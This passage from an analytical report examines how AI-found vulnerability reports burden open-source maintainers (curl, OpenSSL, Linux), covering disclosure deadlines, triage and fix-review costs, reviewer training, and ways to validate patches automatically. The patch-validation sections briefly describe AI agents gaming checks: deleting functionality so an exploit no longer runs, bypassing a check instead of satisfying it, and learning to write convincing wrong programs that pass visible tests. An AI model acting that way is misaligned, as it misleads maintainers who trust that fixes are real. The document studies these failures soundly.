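In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers patch without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and may miss them. And its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

The first reason is now much weaker. By late August, every report sent by 22 May was more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would still have no known patch in November. Some of these were probably duplicates or false alarms that didn't need a patch. But Anthropic now acknowledges that some serious vulnerabilities have passed its deadline without being made public, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

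Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only patched bugs, so it leaves out the ones that have waited longest.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues for shorter deadlines because when one model can find a bug, others increasingly can too, so a private report no longer keeps a flaw secret for months. From January 2027, the deadline is 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic may give maintainers who are making progress 14 more days, and it will generally accept their assessment of a flaw's severity. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

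ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Google's Project Zero will also shorten its patch deadline, from 90 days to 60 in February and to 30 in January 2028. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

A deadline also limits how many open reports a project can handle on time. If a project repairs three vulnerabilities a week in the order they arrive, it can have 38 open reports and still meet a 90-day deadline for each. With a 30-day deadline, it can have only 12. The shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to put security reports ahead of other work, but it doesn't give them more people. Maintainers who still can't keep up must either miss the deadline or spend less time on each fix.

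Anthropic's promise about pacing is therefore at least as important as the deadline. The company says it won't send large volumes of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain, unless attackers are already using the flaws. The promise doesn't limit how many findings anyone else with a capable model can send. VulnCheck traced 442 of the 93,450 vulnerabilities published in 2026 to Anthropic, or about 0.5%.

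### The load on OpenSSL, curl and Linux

OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. The project says in an Infosecurity Magazine commentary that a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the past twelve months led to 43 published vulnerabilities. Engineers also had to read, investigate and answer the other nine in ten reports.

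According to the commentary, rejecting a report can take more expert time than confirming one. To reject a report, an engineer must be satisfied that *no* attacker could exploit the supposed flaw, and a reviewer must reach the same kind of conclusion before accepting a fix. Triage is easier than reviewing a fix only when the report is correct and includes an input that demonstrates the flaw.

Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said the new ones from Anthropic were as good as people's and sometimes better. He said an engineer could verify a report right away when it came with a real exploit.

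The most detailed account of one batch comes from curl, a tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an email of 5 November that reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, posted them to its public issue tracker over several days to soften the impact on his colleagues. Their initial verdicts were:

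| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck had cast doubt on Anthropic's 94.2% by citing an earlier tally, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. In the final tally, curl rejected a larger share, 40 of 45. But comparing these results with Anthropic's figure is unfair, because the outside firms had not screened these reports and Anthropic had rated 44 of them low severity. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that bugs had been labeled vulnerabilities far too readily.

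More important for the maintainers' workload, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, and 11 of those problems were still unresolved on 18 November. Many of the reports included proposed patches. A few of these were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix herself. Someone also has to read the patches carefully. The completely wrong report, for example, had the issue backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

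In September 2025, curl's seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. If each report took eight hours of work in total, the team would have spent about 28 hours a week on triage, or four hours per member. At that rate, a single email containing 45 reports would take 360 hours, more than a working week for every member of the team.

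Curl's maintainers have tried several ways to cope, including not accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that they could then review queued pull requests and work on neglected code. This is some of the most direct evidence that triage takes time away from reviewing changes, although those pull requests were mostly for features rather than security fixes.

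Since 26 October, curl has also handled low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the key maintainers were overloaded and had to act to survive. The change lets outsiders share the work, though each report still takes as much of it. It may also improve the review of fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers now use AI to check the fixes for omissions, and Stenberg hopes they will find these before a release instead of after it. The drawback is that attackers learn about the flaws sooner.

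The same scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and curl confirmed it within hours. The maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks but chose not to rush further, to avoid making new mistakes. They released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. If an experienced team needs 29 days to fix an urgent flaw that it confirmed within hours, a 30-day deadline leaves very little spare time.

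On the Linux kernel's security list, duplicate reports are a large part of the problem. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. If ten people report one bug, somebody has to work out that the reports share a cause, and the kernel gains only one fix.

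Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a ten-day scan of the Linux kernel in October in which OpenAI found 2,300 candidate bugs and reproduced 1,700. The scan also produced 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. It cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $700 for each reproduced bug. In the same ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 bugs of this type, and people were publicly discussing about 300 more. OpenAI says it is submitting patches as well as reports, starting with the most critical bugs. Maintainers will have fewer patches to write, but they still have to review the ones OpenAI submits.

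### What the faster groups had

Other groups have fixed bugs much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Businesses using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

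Anthropic attributes the businesses' speed largely to their fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private exchange between finder and maintainer. A business can assign paid engineers who have the authority to merge a fix as soon as they are satisfied with it. Open source itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Firefox's code is public too. But Mozilla employs engineers and was running the search itself, so it could decide how many findings to take on and who would handle them. Google has similar advantages with Chrome, as well as automated triage and testing.

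The rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's figure for businesses doesn't show how many took part, how serious the flaws were or how many other flaws they left unpatched. A hundred patches a day across several hundred companies might be few for each to handle. Most of the recent discoveries may also be in organisations like these. The broadcaster CNA reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October.

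These counts also don't measure whether the fixes were correct. If one in ten of the 2,100 patches were plausible but wrong, the businesses would still have about 210 flaws they believed they had fixed.

### A $315 scan and a $128,000 bill

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, quotes an example from Contrast Security of what triage costs. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them high severity. If a security engineer spent 30 minutes on each finding, triage would cost about $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. Contrast Security sells application security products, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive to use.

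At 30 minutes each, checking 3,560 findings takes 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks for one person. The total cost implies a wage of about $72 an hour. Each finding cost 9 cents to produce and $36 to check, so human review accounts for more than 99% of the cost.

The result depends heavily on the 30 minutes, which is an assumption.

| Triage policy | Hours | Cost at $72 an hour |
|---|---|---|
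| High-severity findings only, 30 minutes each | 500 | $36,000 |
| All findings, 5 minutes each | 297 | $21,000 |
| All findings, 30 minutes each | 1,780 | $128,000 |
| All findings, 4 hours each | 14,240 | $1,025,000 |

Google's old range for triaging a Chrome report started at 5 minutes, while Stenberg says a curl report takes hours to days. The cheapest option in the table is therefore realistic only for findings that an engineer can confirm or dismiss almost at a glance. Checking only the high-severity findings also saves a lot, but relies on the model's severity ratings. Curl's maintainers found that bugs and vulnerabilities were still poorly separated in AI reports, mostly because of exaggeration. Exaggerated ratings would give engineers more findings to check and reduce the saving.

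The example covers only triage, not writing or reviewing the fixes. The 1Password study found that a model can attempt a fix for a few dollars.

### Whether triage or fix review is holding things up

Stenberg says in his slides that curl's fixes are usually quick once a report is confirmed. If the same is true of other projects, much of the backlog is reports waiting for triage, and maintainers would gain more from help sorting reports than from better ways to judge patches. OpenSSL's experience also suggests this, since nine in ten of the reports it received led to no published vulnerability.

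Anthropic says maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, which suggests that confirmed bugs were also waiting to be fixed. Tuskira found that maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours but repaired the bug much later. Acknowledging a report doesn't mean it has been triaged, so the long wait that follows could be for triage, a patch or a review of the patch.

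Anthropic could help settle this by publishing separate patch rates for the 1,862 reports whose flaws outside firms have already reproduced and rated, and the 3,225 whose flaws maintainers have to reproduce and rate themselves. If triage is the main obstacle, maintainers are likely to patch the first group much sooner, provided the flaws in both groups are similarly serious and hard to fix. If both groups wait equally long, the delay is probably in writing or reviewing the fixes.

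Some remedies projects have adopted would move work from triage to fix review. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept with every vulnerability report, so the finder has to show that the flaw is real. Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to write a patch as well. Both measures save maintainers time, but each well-documented bug that arrives with a patch gives them one more fix to review.

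Better reports have the same effect, because more of them lead to a change in the code. The table below uses invented numbers for a team with 40 hours a week for security work. Reviewing a fix takes three hours. Triaging a report takes two hours in the first two rows, and software cuts that to 15 minutes in the last. The patches arrive with the reports, so the team doesn't have to write them.

| | Reports per week | Share that lead to a fix | Triage hours | Fix review hours | Total |
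|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor reports | 10 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Mostly sound reports | 10 | 90% | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| More reports, faster triage | 30 | 90% | 7.5 | 81 | 88.5 |

In the second row, the team falls behind even though it receives no more reports than before. In the third, triage is barely a problem, but fix review alone takes twice the hours the team has. As in the last two rows, most reports in curl's November batch (91%) identified something to fix.

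The team copes easily if fix review is as quick as Stenberg's remark suggests. At half an hour per fix, the third row needs only 21 hours. The time a sound review takes is therefore the most important unknown in this calculation, and it probably varies a great deal. Hackaday describes a serious flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code whose fix changed only four lines. The kernel had been freeing a piece of memory while another processor core might still be reading it, and the fix made the kernel wait until every reader had finished. To know that those four lines are enough, a reviewer has to consider every part of the kernel that might hold on to that memory.

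A fix may also be quick because nobody looked for what it missed. An overloaded reviewer can raise the handling rate μ in the queue formula by spending less time on each fix. Suppose 40 fixes arrive in a week and 10 of them are wrong. At two hours per fix, a reviewer with 40 hours gets through 20, including about five of the wrong ones. If she catches 80% of those, she accepts one wrong fix and leaves 20 fixes waiting. At one hour per fix, she clears the whole queue, but if her detection rate drops to 60%, she accepts four wrong fixes. A project that tracks only its backlog would rate the faster review as better.

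## Where qualified reviewers come from, and whether their number is shrinking

A project can also clear its queue by adding reviewers. People who doubt this is possible often say the pool of experts is shrinking. That can mean that the number of experts is falling, that it is growing more slowly than the work, or that the share of experts who can judge the newest fixes is falling as models improve, even if nobody leaves.

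Suppose a group of projects has 100 experts, 60 of whom can judge the hardest fixes. A year later it has 110 experts, but only 44 can judge the hardest fixes, and the total number of fixes has doubled. Each expert now has about 80% more fixes to review. Better pay might persuade all 110 to stay, but it wouldn't make the other 66 able to judge the hardest fixes.

### Whether experts are leaving

*AI Finds the Holes*, from the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, makes a typical version of the claim that experts are disappearing. It argues that companies are cutting the engineers who know a codebase best just when those engineers are needed to check AI tools' findings, but it gives no count of them.

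Payroll data suggest that companies are not shedding experienced staff across the kinds of work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with, and software development is among the most exposed. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two fifths of occupations grew by about 10% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. People who can judge a security fix are a tiny part of this group, so their number could still have fallen.

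Open source is a separate case because most maintainers are unpaid (60% in a survey cited by It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*). Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* describes another survey, in which 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Those shares had barely changed since the previous survey, although more people cited poor pay (38%, up from 32%). The survey predates the flood of AI reports in 2026. It also doesn't show whether the number of maintainers is falling, since newcomers may replace those who leave, and someone who quits one project may still maintain another.

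Counting the people who can approve changes would be a better test. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), summarising an article written for the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that projects typically keep a vetted group of contributors to approve changes. Each project governs itself, so figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect. A list of people with permission to merge would also overstate the number of qualified reviewers, because some are inactive and others have never studied an exploit. A more useful measure would be the number of people at each critical project who approved a change to security-sensitive code in the past three months, tracked over several years.

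Serious losses could also fail to show up in national totals. If one person left curl's seven-person security team, the project would lose a seventh of its security reviewers, but a workforce survey would show no change.

### Whether the work is growing faster

The evidence that work is growing faster than the pool of reviewers is much stronger, though most of it concerns triage. According to the OpenSSL commentary in Infosecurity Magazine, the number of skilled people isn't growing as fast as the reports. The commentary gives no headcount, but the claim is hard to doubt because OpenSSL's monthly reports and enquiries have grown almost eightfold since 2025. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a maintainer may need two to eight hours for one report.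 At that rate, nine reports a month take 18 to 72 hours and 70 take 140 to 560 hours, or up to three and a half full-time jobs. OpenSSL's actual workload may be lower because some of the messages it receives are only enquiries.

The number of security fixes needing review might fall if models eventually find all the old bugs in a codebase. A project that began training reviewers today could then have them ready only after the peak. That favors borrowing experts in the short term, but it assumes that new code will add few bugs, which nobody can guarantee.

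### Whether experts can still judge the newest fixes

The claim that a smaller share of experts can judge the newest fixes has the least direct evidence, since no experiment has tested the same reviewers on fixes of increasing difficulty. Some maintainers seem to feel able to judge them, though a reviewer who had missed an error would feel just as confident. One maintainer who took part in OpenAI's Patch the Planet said the patches "only needed minor tweaks", in a comment published by Trail of Bits. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, initially sceptical, called some AI patches "pretty good".

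Even if models don't write cleverer fixes, the share of reviewers able to check them could shrink as models search code that few people still know. Another maintainer said that Patch the Planet had found bugs in "quite obscure corners" that several security audits had missed. A third said it had brought up design decisions from 10, 20 and 30 years ago. The people who made those decisions may have left, and then even an easy fix needs a reviewer who can work out what the old code was for.

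### How a newcomer becomes a reviewer

Reviewers learn mainly by writing fixes and having someone criticise them. Suppose a new contributor proposes fix A from the earlier C example, which checks the length only in `read_header`. A maintainer asks her what else calls `store_field`. She searches, finds `read_comment` and moves the check. Next time she looks for other callers before anyone asks. After several years of this, she knows which functions are supposed to check lengths and why some odd-looking limits exist, and the maintainers trust her to review other people's changes.

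AI could interrupt this process. If agents fix the small bugs, newcomers have fewer easy changes to start on. If a contributor passes the maintainer's question to a model and submits its answer, the project gets fix B, but the contributor may not learn to look for other callers. A good report or patch also used to show that its author understood the code, which helped maintainers decide whom to teach. Robinson told Axios that many people who now submit vulnerability reports can't answer follow-up questions about them.

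Teaching also takes time from the people with the longest queues. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of junior hiring, models this trade-off by having each junior use some of a senior's time and later become a senior. In an invented example, a maintainer teaches a newcomer for three hours a week for a year, after which the newcomer reviews fixes for six hours a week. The project spends 156 hours on teaching and recovers them in another 26 weeks, so it breaks even after 18 months. If heavy use of AI stretches the learning to two years, the project spends 312 hours and breaks even after three years. A volunteer may well leave before then, and a maintainer who is already behind may decide not to start.

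### A trial of learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that AI can impair learning. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none had used before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

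The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest in finding errors, the skill closest to fix review, and smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The gap appeared at every level of experience, and over half the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

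The trial measured what people knew right after a session of about an hour. Over years of work on the same code, a maintainer might make up the loss, or small losses might accumulate. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chat assistants, because agents let users take even less part in the work. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells such agents and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

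Projects might also struggle to make newcomers practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The participants were paid crowd workers, and a volunteer who wants to learn the code has more reason to comply.

It is unclear whether the same thing is happening across the profession. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from established ones, in a way that fits AI-assisted practice, but its tests do not establish that AI caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are small. Open-source statistics have a similar limitation, because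 the number of merged patches could hold steady for years after projects had stopped training reviewers.

### What AI could add

How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
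| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the scores are consistent with the hope that AI could train reviewers faster. A newcomer could ask a model why fix A is incomplete without using a maintainer's time, then search for other callers herself. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning trainees to learn security review with explanations from a model, with ready-made answers, or with no AI, then testing them all unaided several months later.

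A generalist with a good AI assistant might also do part of a specialist's work without becoming a specialist. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which call-centre workers resolved 15% more issues with AI, and report that less skilled workers tend to gain most across several kinds of work. They also cite an experiment in which non-technical consultants did data science with AI's help but lost the extra ability once they no longer had the AI. In fix review, such a generalist would add capacity when the assistant was right, but would have little knowledge of her own to help her notice when it was wrong.

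AI can free experts from routine work too. Trail of Bits estimates that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, took less than a day to build a set of bug-finding tests that would have taken one of the firm's specialists two to three weeks. But this saved time in finding bugs, which can lengthen the queue for triage. In fix review, handing routine cases to AI would give experts more time for hard ones, but it would also take away the cases newcomers learn on.

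### Fewer jobs for young programmers

Many future reviewers would normally learn in paid junior jobs, and employers are hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring and that departures did not rise.

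They do not claim that AI caused the gap. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and shows how adjusting for other possible causes affects the difference. It uses firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
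| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. One possible explanation is that something other than AI hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling. Another is that AI replaces the textbook knowledge graduates bring, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

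Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. They have since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and about 13 of those points only reversed the boom. For 2022 to 2024, the gap is 2.2 points in national survey data, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the sectors closest to the work discussed here, the two figures are close (21.3 and 23.1 points).

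Remote work is the most disputed alternative to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries up to 2025. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so either factor on its own predicts a fall in the share of new hires who are junior. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The economist David Deming adds that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in his newsletter Forked Lightning). Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the hiring analysis on their payroll data and still found an AI effect. They think the results differ because the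 data do.

What employers can do about the decline in junior hiring depends on its cause. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback, with the youngest gaining most. If distance is the problem, managers can arrange more feedback, and open-source projects have long trained contributors through written comments. If AI is the problem, better models may reduce junior hiring further. Either way, a 23-year-old whom no one hires would have needed years to become a senior reviewer, so these data point to a possible shortage in the 2030s and don't show that the number of experts is already falling.

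### Buying time from existing experts

Most attempts to add capacity now rely on existing experts. Six outside firms triage Anthropic's findings, and experts working on Patch the Planet both triage findings and write fixes. According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first phase of Patch the Planet. In the first week, its engineers worked on 19 projects and filed 51 issues alongside the 64 pull requests mentioned earlier. They reviewed every security finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, which meant reproducing the evidence, removing duplicates and correcting the severity.

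These engineers already had experience with this work. According to Trail of Bits' *Celebrating our 2025 open-source contributions* (2026), more than 90 outside projects merged over 375 of the firm's pull requests in 2025. Patch the Planet therefore moved existing experts to urgent work, and some of the hours it gave maintainers may have come from other security work.

The help is still valuable. One maintainer called it "quite a joy" to hand triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the firm's private reports. But by early November, the programme's public tracker listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and 1,376 still had no patch. Projects had merged 472 of the 679 patches written. One engineer-week for each of the 72 projects would total about a year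 and a half of one person's work, but the launch involved dozens of engineers and probably used more.

Neither company says how many people were trained, but the programme leaves behind tests, documentation and descriptions of the attacks each project is meant to resist. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false positives in its candidate findings. Newcomers can also learn from such documents, especially if the maintainers write down the decades-old design decisions that the engineers uncovered. The documents may do more for the future supply of reviewers than the patches do.

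Grants could pay for teaching directly. When Project Glasswing began, Anthropic gave $2.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, which funds security work in open-source projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Zorz reports that the foundation brought in $2.4 million in 2024, so the gift equals nearly two thirds of that year's income. At the $72 an hour implied by the earlier triage example, the combined $4 million would pay for about 55,000 hours of work, or 28 people working full time for a year.

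Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, 25 times as much as the cash. Credits can help maintainers test and study patches, but they also pay for more findings and patches that somebody has to review. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, expects AI to relieve maintainers of tedious security work and so give people "more incentive to become a maintainer". That could happen, but he gives no recruitment figures and doesn't say how much of the grant money will pay for training.

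Paying current volunteers is probably the quickest way to add hours of qualified review. A maintainer who goes from five unpaid hours a week to 40 paid ones adds as much time as seven new volunteers working five hours each, and she already knows the code. The project then depends even more on one person, so some of the paid hours should go to teaching a successor.

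## What tests, fuzzing and proofs can take off the reviewer

A project can also save its reviewers time by automating part of the checking. Software can rerun the attack, run tests, try thousands of generated inputs, or prove mathematically that a certain error can't happen. All four help with fix review, but only rerunning the attack also helps with triage.

The table shows how each check would handle the two fixes from the earlier C example. Fix A checks the length in `read_header`, and Fix B checks it in `store_field`. Suppose the file format allows 300-byte headers. Both fixes are then wrong because they reject valid files, and under Fix A a comment in the file can still trigger the overflow.

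| Check | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the proof of concept (a 300-byte header) | Passes | Passes |
| Run the project's existing tests (short fields only) | Passes | Passes |
| Try other attacks, including a 300-byte comment | Fails | Passes |
| Fuzz both callers | Fails | Passes |
| Compare with the old program on inputs it handled safely | Passes | Passes |
| Compare with a rival fix that enlarges the buffer | Differs | Differs |
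| Prove that the copy never overruns the buffer | Fails | Passes |

### Rerunning the attack and the old tests

Rerunning the proof of concept without triggering the flaw shows a reviewer that the patch blocks that one input, provided that the attack really ran. *P2Patch*, the repair system that attacks its own patches, records a timeout, a failed build or a missing test program as "inconclusive", because a broken set-up can otherwise look like a successful fix. Test results can also be wrong because software misreads the test logs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which correcting this software changed the verdicts on 79 patches.

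The project's existing tests check whether the program still works in the cases they cover, so they can catch crude repairs that the proof of concept misses. In PatchBench, for example, one agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted a certain kind of data, so the dangerous code no longer ran and the attack failed.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how many wrong patches pass both of these checks. They ran three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, on 209 real vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects. The systems produced 2,952 patches that stopped the proof of concept and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the new tests that the projects' developers had written for their own fixes. The researchers compared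 the remaining 1,702 with the developers' fixes by hand and found another 172 that were wrong because they bypassed a check instead of satisfying it. By this count, 48% of the patches that passed both basic checks were wrong.

One of the flaws was in PHP's `range` function. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, because PHP converts the text `'0'` to a number. The function checked whether both values were text by adding their type codes, but some mixed pairs gave the same total, so PHP treated a number as text and crashed. The developers corrected this check. The AI patch instead made the function report an error unless both values were text, which stopped the crash but also rejected this valid call. No existing test covered the call, but the developers' new test checked that it returned the ten expected numbers.

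The models in this study are now old, and the 42.3% probably includes some secure patches. Wang and colleagues describe attack replays and test suites as "complete but not sound", meaning they accept every correct patch and some wrong ones. But tests that require one particular design also reject correct patches, so the maintainers of *PatchEval* (2025), a set of real vulnerabilities for testing repair agents, revised some of its tests in July 2026.

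A maintainer who receives an AI patch doesn't have the test that developers would write for the fix. Yu and colleagues found that developers usually make this test by running the proof of concept on the repaired program and recording what it should do. An agent could do the same with its own patch and show the maintainer the result. A PHP maintainer might need a while to follow the type codes, but she would see at once that an error message is the wrong answer to `range(9.9, '0')`. But if she approved that recording without looking at it, the project would gain a test that passes only if the program gives the wrong answer.

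### Looking for other attacks

The next step is to attack the patched program in new ways. How much this helps depends on which variants somebody tries. Fix A would stop attacks that use headers of 257, 300 and 10,000 bytes, and only an attack that uses a comment would expose its flaw.

*P2Patch* gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file in an archive so that the library wrote it outside the intended folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path. That stopped the reported attack and deeper versions of it. But a path into `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder. The developers corrected this mistake in 2025. CriticGPT caught the same mistake in the `/safedir` program.

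*P2Patch* repeatedly attacked and repaired its own patches for 101 vulnerabilities, and the final patch had to block every attack that had succeeded. The researchers then tested the final patches with exploits the system had never seen. The patches blocked 84.7% of the attack paths that the official fixes closed, compared with 78.1% for a single repair by Claude Code. They also blocked 62.5% of the paths that the official fixes left open, compared with 42.1% for the single repair. The extra attacks helped, but the final patches still left open about 15% of the paths that human fixes had closed.

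Keeping some exploits hidden from the agent matters because it can shape its patch to the tests it sees. In the earlier experiment with programming puzzles, a model trained to pass two easy tests mostly learned to write more convincing wrong programs. If a project gives an agent all its tests, they can't serve as independent evidence about the agent's patch.

Fuzzing automates the search for variants. It needs a harness, which is a small program that feeds generated inputs to the code, and usually a sanitizer, which reports memory errors as they happen. Shen and colleagues used two kinds of fuzzer for PatchBench, with ten minutes of machine time each. A directed fuzzer, which followed the path of the original attack and then branched off, produced a median of 33 new attacks per flaw, compared with four for an ordinary fuzzer that explored the program more widely. In the C example, either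 kind would probably find the overflow in Fix A quickly if the harness called `read_comment`, but a harness that called only `read_header` would never reach it.

Fuzzing also needs a way to recognise a successful attack. A sanitizer can report an overflow, but the plexus-utils program doesn't crash when it writes a file to the wrong folder. For flaws in file access, permissions or database queries, somebody first has to write a rule that defines a successful attack.

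### Comparing what the program does

None of these attacks would show that Fix B rejects valid headers, because rejecting a header doesn't crash the program. To find such damage, a project can run the same harmless inputs through two versions of the program and compare the outputs. PatchBench compares each patched program with one that contains a correct fix. This comparison caught an error in assimp, a library that loads 3D models, where Claude Code had rewritten a loop to stop an overflow, but the new loop changed the number of faces in the model.

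Without this comparison, the agents' success rates would have looked 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Codex produced 18 patches that failed only this check. Shen and colleagues read all 18 and concluded that none properly fixed the flaw.

Differences are harder to interpret when nobody has settled what the program should do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study of 877 patches that had passed the usual tests for ordinary bugs. Comparing them with the developers' fixes flagged 260. Researchers examined 77 of those by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. In some cases the intended result was unclear, and in others the developers' fix had changed something by accident.

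The table shows how much PatchBench's checks can achieve together on the patches that Codex wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol for the 213 tasks. Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches that passed every check and found that 7.1% still left part of the root cause in place. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, assuming that every patch that failed a check was wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong patches that reviewers would need to catch to keep errors below one in twenty accepted fixes, if they also rejected 10% of the correct patches.

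| Checks | Patches that pass | Wrong among them | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 207 | 43% | 94% |
| Also the new attacks from fuzzing | 174 | 33% | 90% |
| Also the comparison of outputs and the project's tests | 126 | 7% | 38% |

This is a very large saving. The best rate in the Braz experiments, 81%, is well short of 94% but far above 38%. The machine would also remove 87 of the 213 patches from the reviewer's workload. The remaining 7% is close to a figure for security patches in general. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 7% of security patches did not fully fix the flaw and another 5% added a new one.

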